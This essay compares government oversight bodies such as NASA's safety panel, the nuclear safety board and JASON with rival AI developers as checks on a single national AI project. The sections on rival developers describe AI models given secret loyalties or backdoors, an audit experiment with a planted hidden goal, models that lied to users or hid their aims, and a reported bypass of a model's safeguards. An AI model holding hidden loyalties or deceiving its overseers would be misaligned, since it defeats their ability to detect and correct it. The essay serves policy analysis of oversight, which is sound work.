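# Independent oversight bodies in government technology programs, and whether they could replace rival AI developers as checks

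## Four oversight bodies and the AI question they bear on

An independent oversight body is a standing group of experts whose job is to find mistakes in a program that other people run. Since the 1960s, the US government has worked with several in crewed spaceflight, mission software, nuclear weapons plants and military research, where an uncaught error can kill people or waste billions of dollars. Their record bears on a proposal to have only one organization build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

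Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several competing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now build it, each with its own staff and methods. Some people would replace this competition with a single AI project, a government-led program that does all frontier AI development in a country or an alliance. An engineer with years of experience training large models at one company is about as well placed as anyone to notice another company's mistakes, and has a commercial reason to point them out. A merger would weaken this check because engineers from both companies would have the same employer and probably share much of their code.

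Some proposals for a single AI project would add a safety board to make up for the lack of rival developers. Whether that could work depends on how far an appointed body can do what a rival does. An appointed body is a standing group of experts named to examine a program's work, and it does not build the technology itself. A rival developer builds the same kind of system with its own staff and methods, and has an interest in finding the other's mistakes. The case for either starts from the premise that developers are poor judges of their own work. NASA explains in its software handbook that even a developer's internal test team works alongside the engineers and regards the product as partly its own.

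### The four bodies

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel advises NASA and Congress on safety. Congress established the Panel after the Apollo spacecraft fire of January 1967, according to NASA's *Background*, a short history on the Panel's website.

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation facility in Fairmont, West Virginia (the Fairmont facility) checks mission software that others have written. It checks whether the software meets its written requirements (verification) and whether those requirements describe the right thing to build (validation). NASA set up the program in 1993 on the recommendations of the National Research Council and the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

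The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the DNFSB, or the Board) oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. Congress created it in 1988.

JASON is a group of 30 to 40 scientists, mostly academics, who have advised US defense and energy agencies since 1960. They meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to study technical questions for government agencies, which pay them for the work (Finkbeiner, 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*).

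The Fairmont facility and JASON don't quite fit the definition of an appointed body. The facility is a NASA office with staff but no named panel of members, and JASON selected its own members.

These four American cases are a small sample, chosen because they are well documented. That biases the sample toward bodies that left records, such as those that report to Congress every year. It may miss bodies that a program ignored and then quietly closed, since they may have left no records.

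NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* sets out the Panel's formal terms, and DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) sets out the Board's. Two entries in NASA's software handbook, *SWE-141* and *SWE-179*, govern the Fairmont facility's work. JASON has no founding statute, so this section relies on Finkbeiner's account.

| | The Panel | The Fairmont facility | The Board | JASON |
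|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Under the NASA Authorization Act of 1968 | 1993 | 1988 | 1960 |
| Triggering event | Apollo fire, 1967 | Challenger accident, 1986 | No single accident; safety problems at aging weapons plants | The Soviet satellite Sputnik, 1957 |
| Who picks members | NASA's Administrator: up to nine, of whom four may be NASA employees | No members; a NASA program under Goddard Space Flight Center | The President, with Senate consent: five, at most three from one party | JASON's own management |
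| Who pays | NASA, about $700,000 a year | NASA, normally from a budget separate from the project's | Congress | Sponsoring agencies, study by study |
| What it may see | Safety studies and operations plans "referred to it" | Requirements, designs, code and tests of the projects it checks | Whatever facilities, staff and information it considers necessary, subject to clearance and need to know | What the sponsor provides; members hold top-secret clearances |
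| Does it publish? | Yes, a yearly report to NASA and Congress | Findings go to the project's managers, engineers and assurance staff | Yes, its recommendations, unless classified | Sometimes; most reports are classified or restricted |
| Must the program reply? | The charter states no such duty | Yes, to every issue | Yes, within 45 days of publication | No general duty |

None of the four bodies has binding authority, meaning the legal power to stop or permit an action. The Board most resembles a regulator because it can issue subpoenas and station inspectors at the sites. But under its statute, nothing the Board does in reviewing a new facility's design "may delay or prevent" construction.

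### Five points of independence

Independence here means a body's freedom from the program it checks. A body can be free in some respects but not others, so it is better to judge independence on five points than to give a single verdict. The points are who picks the members, who funds the body, who controls its access to the program, who clears its publications, and whether the program must respond to it.

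The Administrator who appoints all of the Panel's members also runs the agency they review. The Board has more safeguards. The President nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and the number from any one party is limited. Members also may not work for the Energy Department or have significant financial ties to it. But the President and Senate can still weaken the Board by leaving seats empty. In *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the Board had fallen to two members, below its quorum of three, and would lose its ability to issue recommendations if it had only one. It was down to one member by the summer of 2026.

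JASON is more vulnerable than the Board to financial pressure from the agencies it advises. "We operate on billable hours," its incoming head, Gerald Joyce, told Finkbeiner. Its budget is the total of the studies it has been hired to do, so a sponsor that dislikes its findings can stop commissioning them. The Pentagon office that sponsored JASON refused to renew its support in 2019, as the Federation of American Scientists recounted the following year, and Congress had to step in. Congress funds the Board directly, with $42 million for fiscal 2026 according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, so the Energy Department cannot cut off its funding by itself.

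Access is the ability to see facilities, documents, staff and systems without asking the program's permission each time. The Board has a legal right to "prompt and unfettered access" to all of these. In a July report to Congress, the Board (DNFSB, 2026) listed eight requests that the department had explicitly refused in the first half of the year. One concerned a regular call on which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons plants, discusses safety problems with its sites. The Board's staff had long had access to the call, but the NNSA withdrew it, saying the call was for its own personnel and contractors. This is the Board's account, though the refusals it quotes are specific and dated.

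Control over publication matters most when a finding is inconvenient. JASON chose its own members and reached its own conclusion in a study, ordered by Congress, of how the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons age, but its sponsor, the NNSA, decided who could read it. JASON finished an unclassified summary in March 2026. The cover of *Plutonium Aging* (2026) restricts it to the NNSA and its contractors, and a copy of the summary that became public in July had both pages of text blacked out. The NNSA released the text on August 7 but withheld the full report, as Liang reported in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026). The summary's main finding was that the plutonium is aging slowly and that the changes so far do not call present weapons performance into question. Liang notes that this may complicate the agency's case for resuming large-scale production of new cores.

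The Board's founders were most exacting about the department's duty to answer. The Secretary of Energy must state in writing whether the department accepts or rejects each recommendation. If the Secretary rejects one, the Board must reaffirm or revise it, and the Secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons and send it to Congress. The Fairmont facility has a weaker right to an answer. Project managers must respond to every issue it raises and track each one until it is closed, but they may do so by justifying why the project will accept the risk.

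NASA uses a narrower test for the Fairmont facility. It requires technical independence (the checkers took no part in building the software), managerial independence (a separate chain of command, and freedom to choose what to analyze and how) and financial independence (a budget outside the developer's control). The list is sensible, and its technical requirement covers something the five points leave out. The requirements don't determine which projects the facility checks. Large and crewed missions qualify automatically. For other projects, an earlier version of NASA's rule let the agency's chief of safety decide. Now the projects' own superiors decide, namely the heads of the mission directorates, the divisions that run the missions.

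### Independence, detection and action

Defenders of an oversight body tend to point to its independence, while critics point to the accidents that happened anyway. They are often answering different questions: whether the body stayed independent, whether it found the errors that mattered, and whether the program acted on what it found.

Independence is the easiest of these to study because appointments, budgets and refusals leave records. Detection is much harder to study. Accidents expose errors that the checker missed or reported in vain, but not those it caught in time, so a checker may get no credit for preventing an accident. JASON's detection record is even harder to study because between half and three-quarters of its studies were classified when Finkbeiner wrote, and the group does not formally track what became of them.

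A program heeds a finding when it changes a decision, a design or a schedule because of it, rather than only replying to it. In one clear case, the Panel recommended in 2012 that NASA set a standard for how critical a project must be before independent software checking becomes compulsory, and that a named person accept the risk wherever the checking was not done. NASA agreed and replaced a multi-step selection process with fixed criteria that became part of its engineering rules, although nothing in the Panel's charter obliged it to do so.

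The Board's Recommendation 2020-1 is a counterexample. It found that the Energy Department's nuclear safety requirements were too weak to ensure consistent protection of workers and the public. The department answered with an implementation plan, as the law requires, so a count of replies would record this case as a success. But the plan's most important item, a new nuclear safety order, was due in December 2024, and DNFSB's *Report to Congress* (2026), dated January, states that the department had missed that date and could not give a new one. In July, the Board still listed the plan's deliverables as outstanding.

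It is also hard to prove that a program heeded a report, since the program may have changed course for its own reasons around the time the report arrived. The 2012 case is persuasive because NASA itself attributes the new rule to the Panel's recommendation, but many cases will lack that kind of acknowledgment.

The three questions affect one another. During 2025 the Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory for nuclear weapons experiments, which NNSA leaders were thinking of exempting from some of the department's safety requirements. The NNSA did not engage, and its leaders conditionally approved the exemption in the meantime, so a loss of access kept the Board from giving its advice in time. But according to the same DNFSB report, the NNSA's own expert-driven analysis had already found that an exemption was not technically justifiable.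 Because the leaders went ahead despite that finding, it is not clear that a more skilled checker would have helped.

The main argument for using rival AI developers as checks is that people who build the same kind of system should be better at seeing where it fails. But a rival has no right to inspect another company's unreleased models or to require answers from its staff. The law can give an appointed body both rights, though the body may still lack the skill to know what to look for.

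## The case for an appointed safety body in a single AI project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives the fullest account of how to equip an appointed body for this job. She assumes that the US government has taken direct control of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven safety features for the project. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development or how likely it is to do so. Her paper is evidence that it is possible to design a serious board, but she does not argue that a board would be a better check than rival developers.

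A single AI project is still hypothetical. In June 2026, the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judged that the US was not close to formally nationalizing AI companies, although the government's hold on them was growing. Some writers want the government to go further, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

### A board that must say yes

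Congress would create Hastings-Woodhouse's AGI board by statute. Its members would be civilians with enough technical knowledge to judge whether a model is safe, and they would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors working on site. They would mainly decide whether the project could train a large model with more computing power than before, and whether it could use a trained model internally for particular kinds of research.

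To win approval, the project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four checkpoints in the life of one model:

- before pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data;
- after pre-training and before post-training, when developers tune the model for particular tasks and add safety features;
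- before anyone uses the model inside the project, for example to speed up research;
- before the model gets wider permissions, such as access to more systems, data or computing power.

Work could continue past a checkpoint only if a supermajority of the AGI board voted for it. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the fraction. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four votes, so two members could stop a training run. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, like adopting a new test.

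This puts the burden of proof on the project, whereas most safety reviewers have to find a fault before work stops. The project must stop work unless its engineers can show that the risk is acceptable, even if the only problem is that nobody yet knows how to show it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, expects designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The AGI board would set its own limits, perhaps stricter for an irreversible loss of control over an AI system than for other dangers.

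When she wrote, researchers could not produce full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. She accepts that a project following her rules would therefore probably have to pause, and that AGI would arrive later.

Requiring a yes vote would also change the effect of vacancies. Vacancies on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board do not delay the Energy Department, which does not need the board's consent. An AI project that needed its board's vote could not proceed without it, so a President in a hurry would have to fill the seats, but could choose people who were sure to vote yes.

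### Checks between the votes

A model might become dangerous in the middle of a training run, when no vote is due. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let any member of the technical staff halt a run by asking one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the AGI board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision on restarting. She compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production. She admits that a saboteur could abuse the rule, but a saboteur could not keep the run halted for long without support from senior staff.

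Two permanent teams would work below the AGI board. One, an audit team, would check that the project followed its own safety rules and would try to show how its safety methods could fail. She thinks the government's usual auditors probably lack the expertise for this, so she suggests a special inspector general like the one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

At each checkpoint, a separate risk-monitoring team would estimate how likely each kind of disaster would be if the project went ahead. It would have no say in what to do about the risk, because people who must decide how much risk to accept might let that decision bias their estimates. In a 1983 report on risk assessment in the federal government, the National Research Council called for a clear distinction between the two tasks, but it did not recommend separate staffs because they might talk to each other less. Hastings-Woodhouse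 would still separate the staffs and have them meet, perhaps weekly.

The risk-monitoring team is the weakest part of the design, because no one has an established method for forecasting AI catastrophes. She acknowledges this and hopes the estimates will improve with experience. Until they do, the AGI board would be basing its votes on estimates that another competent team might put ten times higher or lower.

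Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take the dispute to a three-person panel, ideally drawn from outside their chain of command. A stand-in could argue for them so that they stayed anonymous. The NRC has a similar process. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the panel to try to settle the dispute, whereas many agencies' dissent channels only pass the complaint upward.

### Why the Interim Committee is a poor model

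The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the atomic bomb, had an oversight body of a sort in the Interim Committee, which the government set up in 1945 to advise the President on nuclear energy. Hastings-Woodhouse approves of the committee in one respect, that it put civilians in charge of nuclear energy during a war.

She objects to how the committee treated scientists. Four physicists advised it from a side panel, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. The government had created the panel partly to appease scientists who feared that the US would use the bomb first and start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Many of the project's scientists disagreed with the panel's position on using the bomb against Japan, and some dissented in the Franck Report and the Szilard petition. The panel provided scientific advice but gave the project's scientists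 little influence.

Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Board as a guide to choosing members. Its statute requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people for the President to draw on. Experts on the dangers of AI are harder to identify. She warns against relying on general research records, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would recruit from military testing organizations and from groups like METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI and Anthropic have already commissioned to evaluate their models. This invites a political fight, because critics could say that she had chosen members for the conclusions they were likely to reach. The same survey found that people who knew these ideas were more worried about the risks.

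She thinks the Board has too little power, since the Energy Department can reject its advice. She worries that when tests are inconclusive, people running a project who fear being overtaken by a foreign adversary will accept some chance of catastrophe. Advice alone may not overcome that fear. It may also work too slowly, since a training run could go wrong well within the 45 days that the department has to reply. The NRC's five-member commission, which makes binding rules for civilian reactors, comes closest to having the authority she wants.

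A board that can stop the country's most important project is itself a concentration of power. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it to technical safety and leave others to decide how to use AI against adversaries or whether to negotiate with them. She concedes that safety judgments will be hard to separate from strategic ones, since a member who fears that China is ahead may tolerate more risk without noticing.

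### What appointment offers that rivalry does not

An appointed body has no product to sell, whereas a rival developer gains from releasing its own model early and has little reason to publicize a fault that its model shares. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that commercial pressure eventually prevails. They say market incentives captured both companies, even though the founders distrusted corporate AI. If the companies fail financially, Schneier and Sanders would turn them into public laboratories overseen by Congress. They don't propose a technical safety board, though, and a congressional committee would probably struggle to judge a training run without one.

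The government can also clear an appointed body for secret work, as it has done with JASON's members, and show it models that no competitor may see. This access matters if a model can be dangerous before release, for instance if someone steals it while only the developer's staff use it. A secret project can still include some outsiders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed a joint venture of the leading companies under government officials. The riskiest training would take place only in secure government data centers, and academic researchers would have places to study the inner workings of large models.

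A rival developer that finds a fault can publish it but cannot order anyone to stop. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and AI companies improvised the decision together, and it was unclear who had the authority to make it. A statute like the one Hastings-Woodhouse wants would specify who decides and what evidence they need.

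The strongest argument for a single project is that it could set one list of conditions for pausing and keep to it without losing ground in a race with a domestic competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less careful developer was pulling ahead. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, gives the ability to pause for even a few months at a time as a main reason for wanting a monopoly.

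But a merger of American or Western companies would still leave Chinese developers as competitors. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* treats the effect on the race with China as unclear. A government project might even race harder if its leaders overestimated the competition. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate office track foreign progress, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

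### If the government is the problem

An appointed body can restrain a project only if the government supports it. A President who wanted to go ahead could appoint allies to the board, ignore its votes or ask a friendly Congress to change the law. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists about how to run a national project. They themselves go further in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), warning that democratic checks on power "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Whoever controlled it might use it to deceive or persuade the officials who were supposed to restrain them.

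They still think a project can have useful checks if it builds them in from the start. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently. The project would need a way to halt development after a serious security breach, or if there was evidence that the AI was too hard to control or that oversight was failing. Dozens of people the two spoke with said AI companies give government officials a filtered account, so overseers would talk to researchers "directly and constantly". Researchers would have a duty to report problems, and nobody would use a highly persuasive model alone.

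Harris and Harris also give the government a selfish reason to accept all this, since credible oversight would help the US win allies in a race with China. I would not put much weight on this in a secret project, where a government could announce strong oversight and then quietly weaken it.

Hastings-Woodhouse would give the AGI board its powers through an act of Congress, so repealing them would take another act. By contrast, President Biden's requirement that companies share safety test results with the government rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

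In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He notes that nobody keeps the government's nuclear arsenal in check by giving private companies nuclear weapons. He would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He is confident that startups would run the project worse than the government, but not that the government would run it competently.

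His argument relies on human officers refusing illegal orders. But Aschenbrenner himself expects AI to have replaced most of the staff of AI companies by the time an executive could use it to seize power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns of a similar problem in government, where nobody may be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order as AI replaces officials. The long record he cites comes from governments that needed many people's cooperation.

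Forethought's plan for an international project would have more than one government back the checks. The US would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders that Forethought suggests, the US would have to persuade at least five others.

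The plan backs these votes with physical controls. Half of the computing power would sit outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and split them among the founders so that two-thirds would have to agree to unlock them. An American President could not undo these controls by replacing a board member or repealing a law. Forethought is tentative about the whole plan, partly because so many governments might decide slowly or badly. It proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". The US would also have to agree in advance to let foreign leaders switch off data centers on its soil.

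## The case for keeping rival AI developers as the check

A safety board works only while the government behind it wants it to. Competing AI companies check each other without anyone in government arranging it, and some writers think this is a good reason not to merge them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought make this case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024, updated March 2025). They mainly fear that a small group could use AI to seize power, but much of their argument applies to any fault a developer would rather hide.

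### What a merger would remove

Hadshar and Davidson use "centralizing" to mean either merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Either would leave fewer organizations with both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. A rival's engineers have both, but many other potential critics have only one. An academic may be eager to find faults but has probably never trained a frontier model, while an engineer inside the project knows how it works but depends on it for a career.

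The two writers worry most about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases in an AI system toward its developers or some other small group. Such a system might give advice that subtly favors the group, or contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. They think a single project could probably install a secret loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts would be able to expose it.

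According to the 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, it is already possible to train openly available models to hold secret loyalties that auditors miss if they can only question the model. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

Rival developers should be unusually useful against secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty only if someone put it there, and a person who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted a competitor's. A suspicious customer could give both models the same work and investigate any differences. This comparison would help less with a dangerous tendency that comes from ordinary training, since companies that train their models in similar ways may all produce it.

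It also matters whom the loyalty serves. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, note that the government's own evaluators all sit in the executive branch. These evaluators have good reason to look for a loyalty to China or to an AI company, but much less reason to look for one to the President. The three want Congress to set up its own evaluator. That would be another appointed body, so their argument is against putting evaluators under the President.

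The same article gives a reason to doubt the companies' independence. The executive branch awards their government contracts, controls export licenses for chips and can bring antitrust cases against them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. All four might be reluctant to report something that would embarrass a customer whose money they want.

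### Policy and competitive survival

A single project could have its own checks. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, making it disclose more about its capabilities and risks, and restricting its right to lobby or to invest in the media. But they point out that such checks would depend on policy and not on the need to compete, which makes them easier to undo. The project could survive if its leaders dropped them, whereas a company that drops its safeguards may lose customers to a competitor that kept them.

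A government that can weaken an oversight board can also merge rival AI developers, so the contrast between the two checks is a little overstated. But a merger would be slow and public, and the owners would probably fight it in court. Vacancies alone can weaken a board, as they did when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum.

A more serious doubt is whether an AI company's survival depends on safety at all. In the comments on Forethought's essay, one critic compared AI safety to companies' environmental records, which have only a small effect on what people buy. Davidson replied that customers benefit directly from an AI that is on their side. The critic later observed that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the critic, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened the hope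 that customers would enforce safety, but thought a government-led project would do little better by default.

The critic expected companies to fix the lies that users notice in everyday work. But a model hiding its real aims would probably behave well there, so customers would have nothing to complain about. A company would lose business over that kind of fault only if an expert found it first.

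### Different methods, different blind spots

Separate teams choose different training data, tests and safety techniques, so one team may notice what another overlooks. This helps less if the teams often make the same mistakes. A single project has to settle on an approach, and its staff may stop looking for problems that the approach can't reveal.

Another reader of the essay offered nuclear fusion as a warning. In the 1960s researchers were trying many reactor designs, but then supporters of one design, the tokamak, argued for building one very large machine instead of many small ones. They won most of the government funding for about half a century, and this reader suspects that much better designs went undiscovered as a result. Someone else replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, in which case the field may have centralized because fusion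 was hard. The commenters didn't settle this, but by one commenter's rough count, about half of today's fusion companies use designs other than the tokamak, so the best design was probably still unknown when the tokamak was getting most of the funding.

Davidson thinks one responsible developer could change how all the others behave. It might produce strong experimental evidence that standard training leads models to seek power, or find a reliable way to align models, meaning to make them pursue the goals their developers intended. He thinks the experimental evidence would be meaningfully less likely to appear if four of the top five companies closed. He would also rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

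The critic believes each new project adds another chance of disaster. If destroying is easier than defending, one badly misaligned system could cause a catastrophe that several good ones could not prevent. If five projects each independently ran a 5 percent risk, the figure the critic uses as an example, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23 percent.

Projects whose mistakes are more independent can check one another better, but at least one of them is also more likely to make a fatal mistake, which complicates the argument from diversity. Which effect matters more depends on whether the other projects can catch that mistake in time. Davidson thought they could for the next few years, but that they might no longer be able to once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. He later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. That seems reasonable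 if the purpose is checking, since the first competent rival adds much more scrutiny than the sixth, while every rival adds to the race.

### Several public laboratories

Rival AI developers could also be nonprofits. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, wants several democracies to support a network of nonprofit laboratories that would work together on defending democracy and protecting against AI systems that escape human control. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he argues that having more than one laboratory would avoid a single point of failure and a concentration of power. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio explained that governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would be independent and would share their classified research only within the network.

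Such laboratories would have no product to rush to market, which removes one of the main objections to rival companies. But they would have less reason than those companies to look for each other's mistakes, and the more they shared, the more likely they would be to adopt the same wrong assumption.

Bengio and 28 co-authors have since proposed something larger. Their paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), argues that mid-sized countries should pool their computing power, researchers and data to build frontier models. The main motive is sovereignty, because a country that relies on American or Chinese models could lose access to them or have its data copied. But the paper also recommends variety, with many small exploratory efforts and a few large projects that differ from one another, because simply scaling up today's methods may not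 be enough. It also suggests considering pooled pre-training. This would save money, but projects that started from the same pre-trained model would all inherit its faults.

Cost is a serious obstacle to keeping a public laboratory at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost about $20 billion to build. Staying at the frontier takes many runs and repeated construction. Tom Reed reports that Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimates this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. A public laboratory that only checked other developers' models could probably manage with less, since its staff would need recent experience training large models, but not the most capable one.

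The idea still has support in 2026. Aventine reports that Bengio, at a conference in Paris, urged countries that don't build frontier AI to work out how to do so. In June, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called for democracies to invest in shared capacity. He told Fortune (2026) that computer scientists learn early not to build a system with a single point of failure. Cohere sells AI models, so it would presumably benefit from the investment. Gomez was also talking about dependence on a few suppliers, and a country could have several suppliers that don't examine each other's work.

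### What rivals cannot see

The main objection to relying on rivals is that they see very little of each other's unreleased systems. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only auditors with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. A rival company normally has no more access than that team had, although OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models in 2025. Before release, a rival usually can't question the model at all.

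Competition may also push every company to skip the same precautions. If a safety test takes two months and none of them can risk the delay, they may all skip it, and then none has much reason to criticize the others. Hadshar and Davidson accept that racing could lead developers to neglect safety and that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies. They also note that a fierce race could make secret loyalties easier to install, because a chief executive could use it to justify moving fast without proper controls.

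They expect competition to counteract some of this, because companies might examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible. The critic in the comments had seen no such "race to the top" in the preceding year, only research with few direct applications and safety policies that were mostly weak.

On access, they argue that competitors have to sell their best systems to keep up, whereas a single project could keep them to itself. Outsiders do see models sooner this way, but that doesn't help if a model is dangerous while only its developer is using it. They also suggest requiring the leading company to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. These rules are meant to stop one company from pulling too far ahead. They would also let rivals inspect a model's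 internals, though only for an older or weaker model and without its training data.

Their answer to racing is regulation. One option they raise is requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That body would be appointed, so their position leaves room for a safety board as long as it oversees several developers. The critic thought regulation this strict would amount to centralization anyway. Davidson disagreed, because the danger he has in mind comes from one project having sole control of the technology.

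Hadshar and Davidson are much less certain than this summary may suggest. They call it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, and their best guess is "probably net bad". They admit that regulation may fail to slow the race, and that someone may yet design a single project with robust checks. Their guess also depends on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent, which is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who thinks the risk is much higher might reasonably accept more concentration of power in return for less racing. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one a country chooses.

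### Four questions of fact

Supporters of an appointed body and supporters of rival developers disagree about how to weigh a dictatorship against a catastrophic accident, which evidence can't settle. They also disagree about how institutions behave, and the record of past programs can help answer that question.

1. Can an appointed body stay independent? Its supporters think a statute, outside appointments and secure funding can protect it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful.
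2. Can it find the errors that matter? It could have the weights and training data that rivals lack. But if there is only one project, almost everyone with recent experience of building frontier models will have worked there, and may share its blind spots.
3. Will the program act on what it finds? That may depend on whether the project needs the board's consent or only its advice.
4. Do rivals do better on these counts? They know how to build such systems, but they see few of them before release and may depend on the same customers as the company they would be criticizing.

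## How much a second checker adds

Supporters of a safety board and supporters of rival AI developers both assume a second checker will catch some of the errors the first one misses. How many it catches depends on its skill and on whether the two checkers tend to miss the same errors.

### When checkers share blind spots

Suppose two checkers examine the same program and each misses a share p of its errors. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is p², or 1 percent when p is 10 percent. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor, who wrote a book on redundancy in government, making the same calculation for a car with two brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, and neither failure affects the other, the driver loses both one time in a hundred.

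People's mistakes are harder to keep separate. Correlated errors are mistakes that two checkers are likely to miss together because they share data, methods or assumptions. The correlation r measures how closely their misses coincide. It is 0 if one checker missing an error makes the other no more or less likely to miss it, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors.

When the first checker misses an error, the second also misses it with probability p + r(1 − p). Multiplying this by p, the share that the first checker misses, gives the share that gets past both:

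p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, both checkers miss 1 percent of errors when r is 0, 5.5 percent when r is 0.5, and 10 percent when r is 1. At r = 1 the second checker adds nothing, even though it catches 90 percent of errors.

A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. If the first checker misses 10 percent of errors, adding an equally accurate colleague whose misses correlate with the first checker's at r = 0.5 leaves 5.5 percent of errors undetected. Adding an outsider who misses 30 percent, but whose misses are unrelated to the first checker's, leaves 3 percent. By the equivalent formula for unequal miss rates, the outsider remains the better choice until its correlation with the first checker reaches about 0.18.

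A board made up of a single AI project's former staff could therefore be excellent and still add little.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to make programs independent by keeping their programmers apart. In N-version programming, programmers working separately write versions of a program from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. Aircraft makers were using related ideas in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. The Space Shuttle carried separately written backup flight software.

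John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave the specification for a simple anti-missile system to students in advanced classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The students wrote 27 programs, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Each program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

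Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults they were looking for. They ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the answers with another program's, which had already gone through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed, or if the program hit an error such as taking the square root of a negative number.

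Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two cases.

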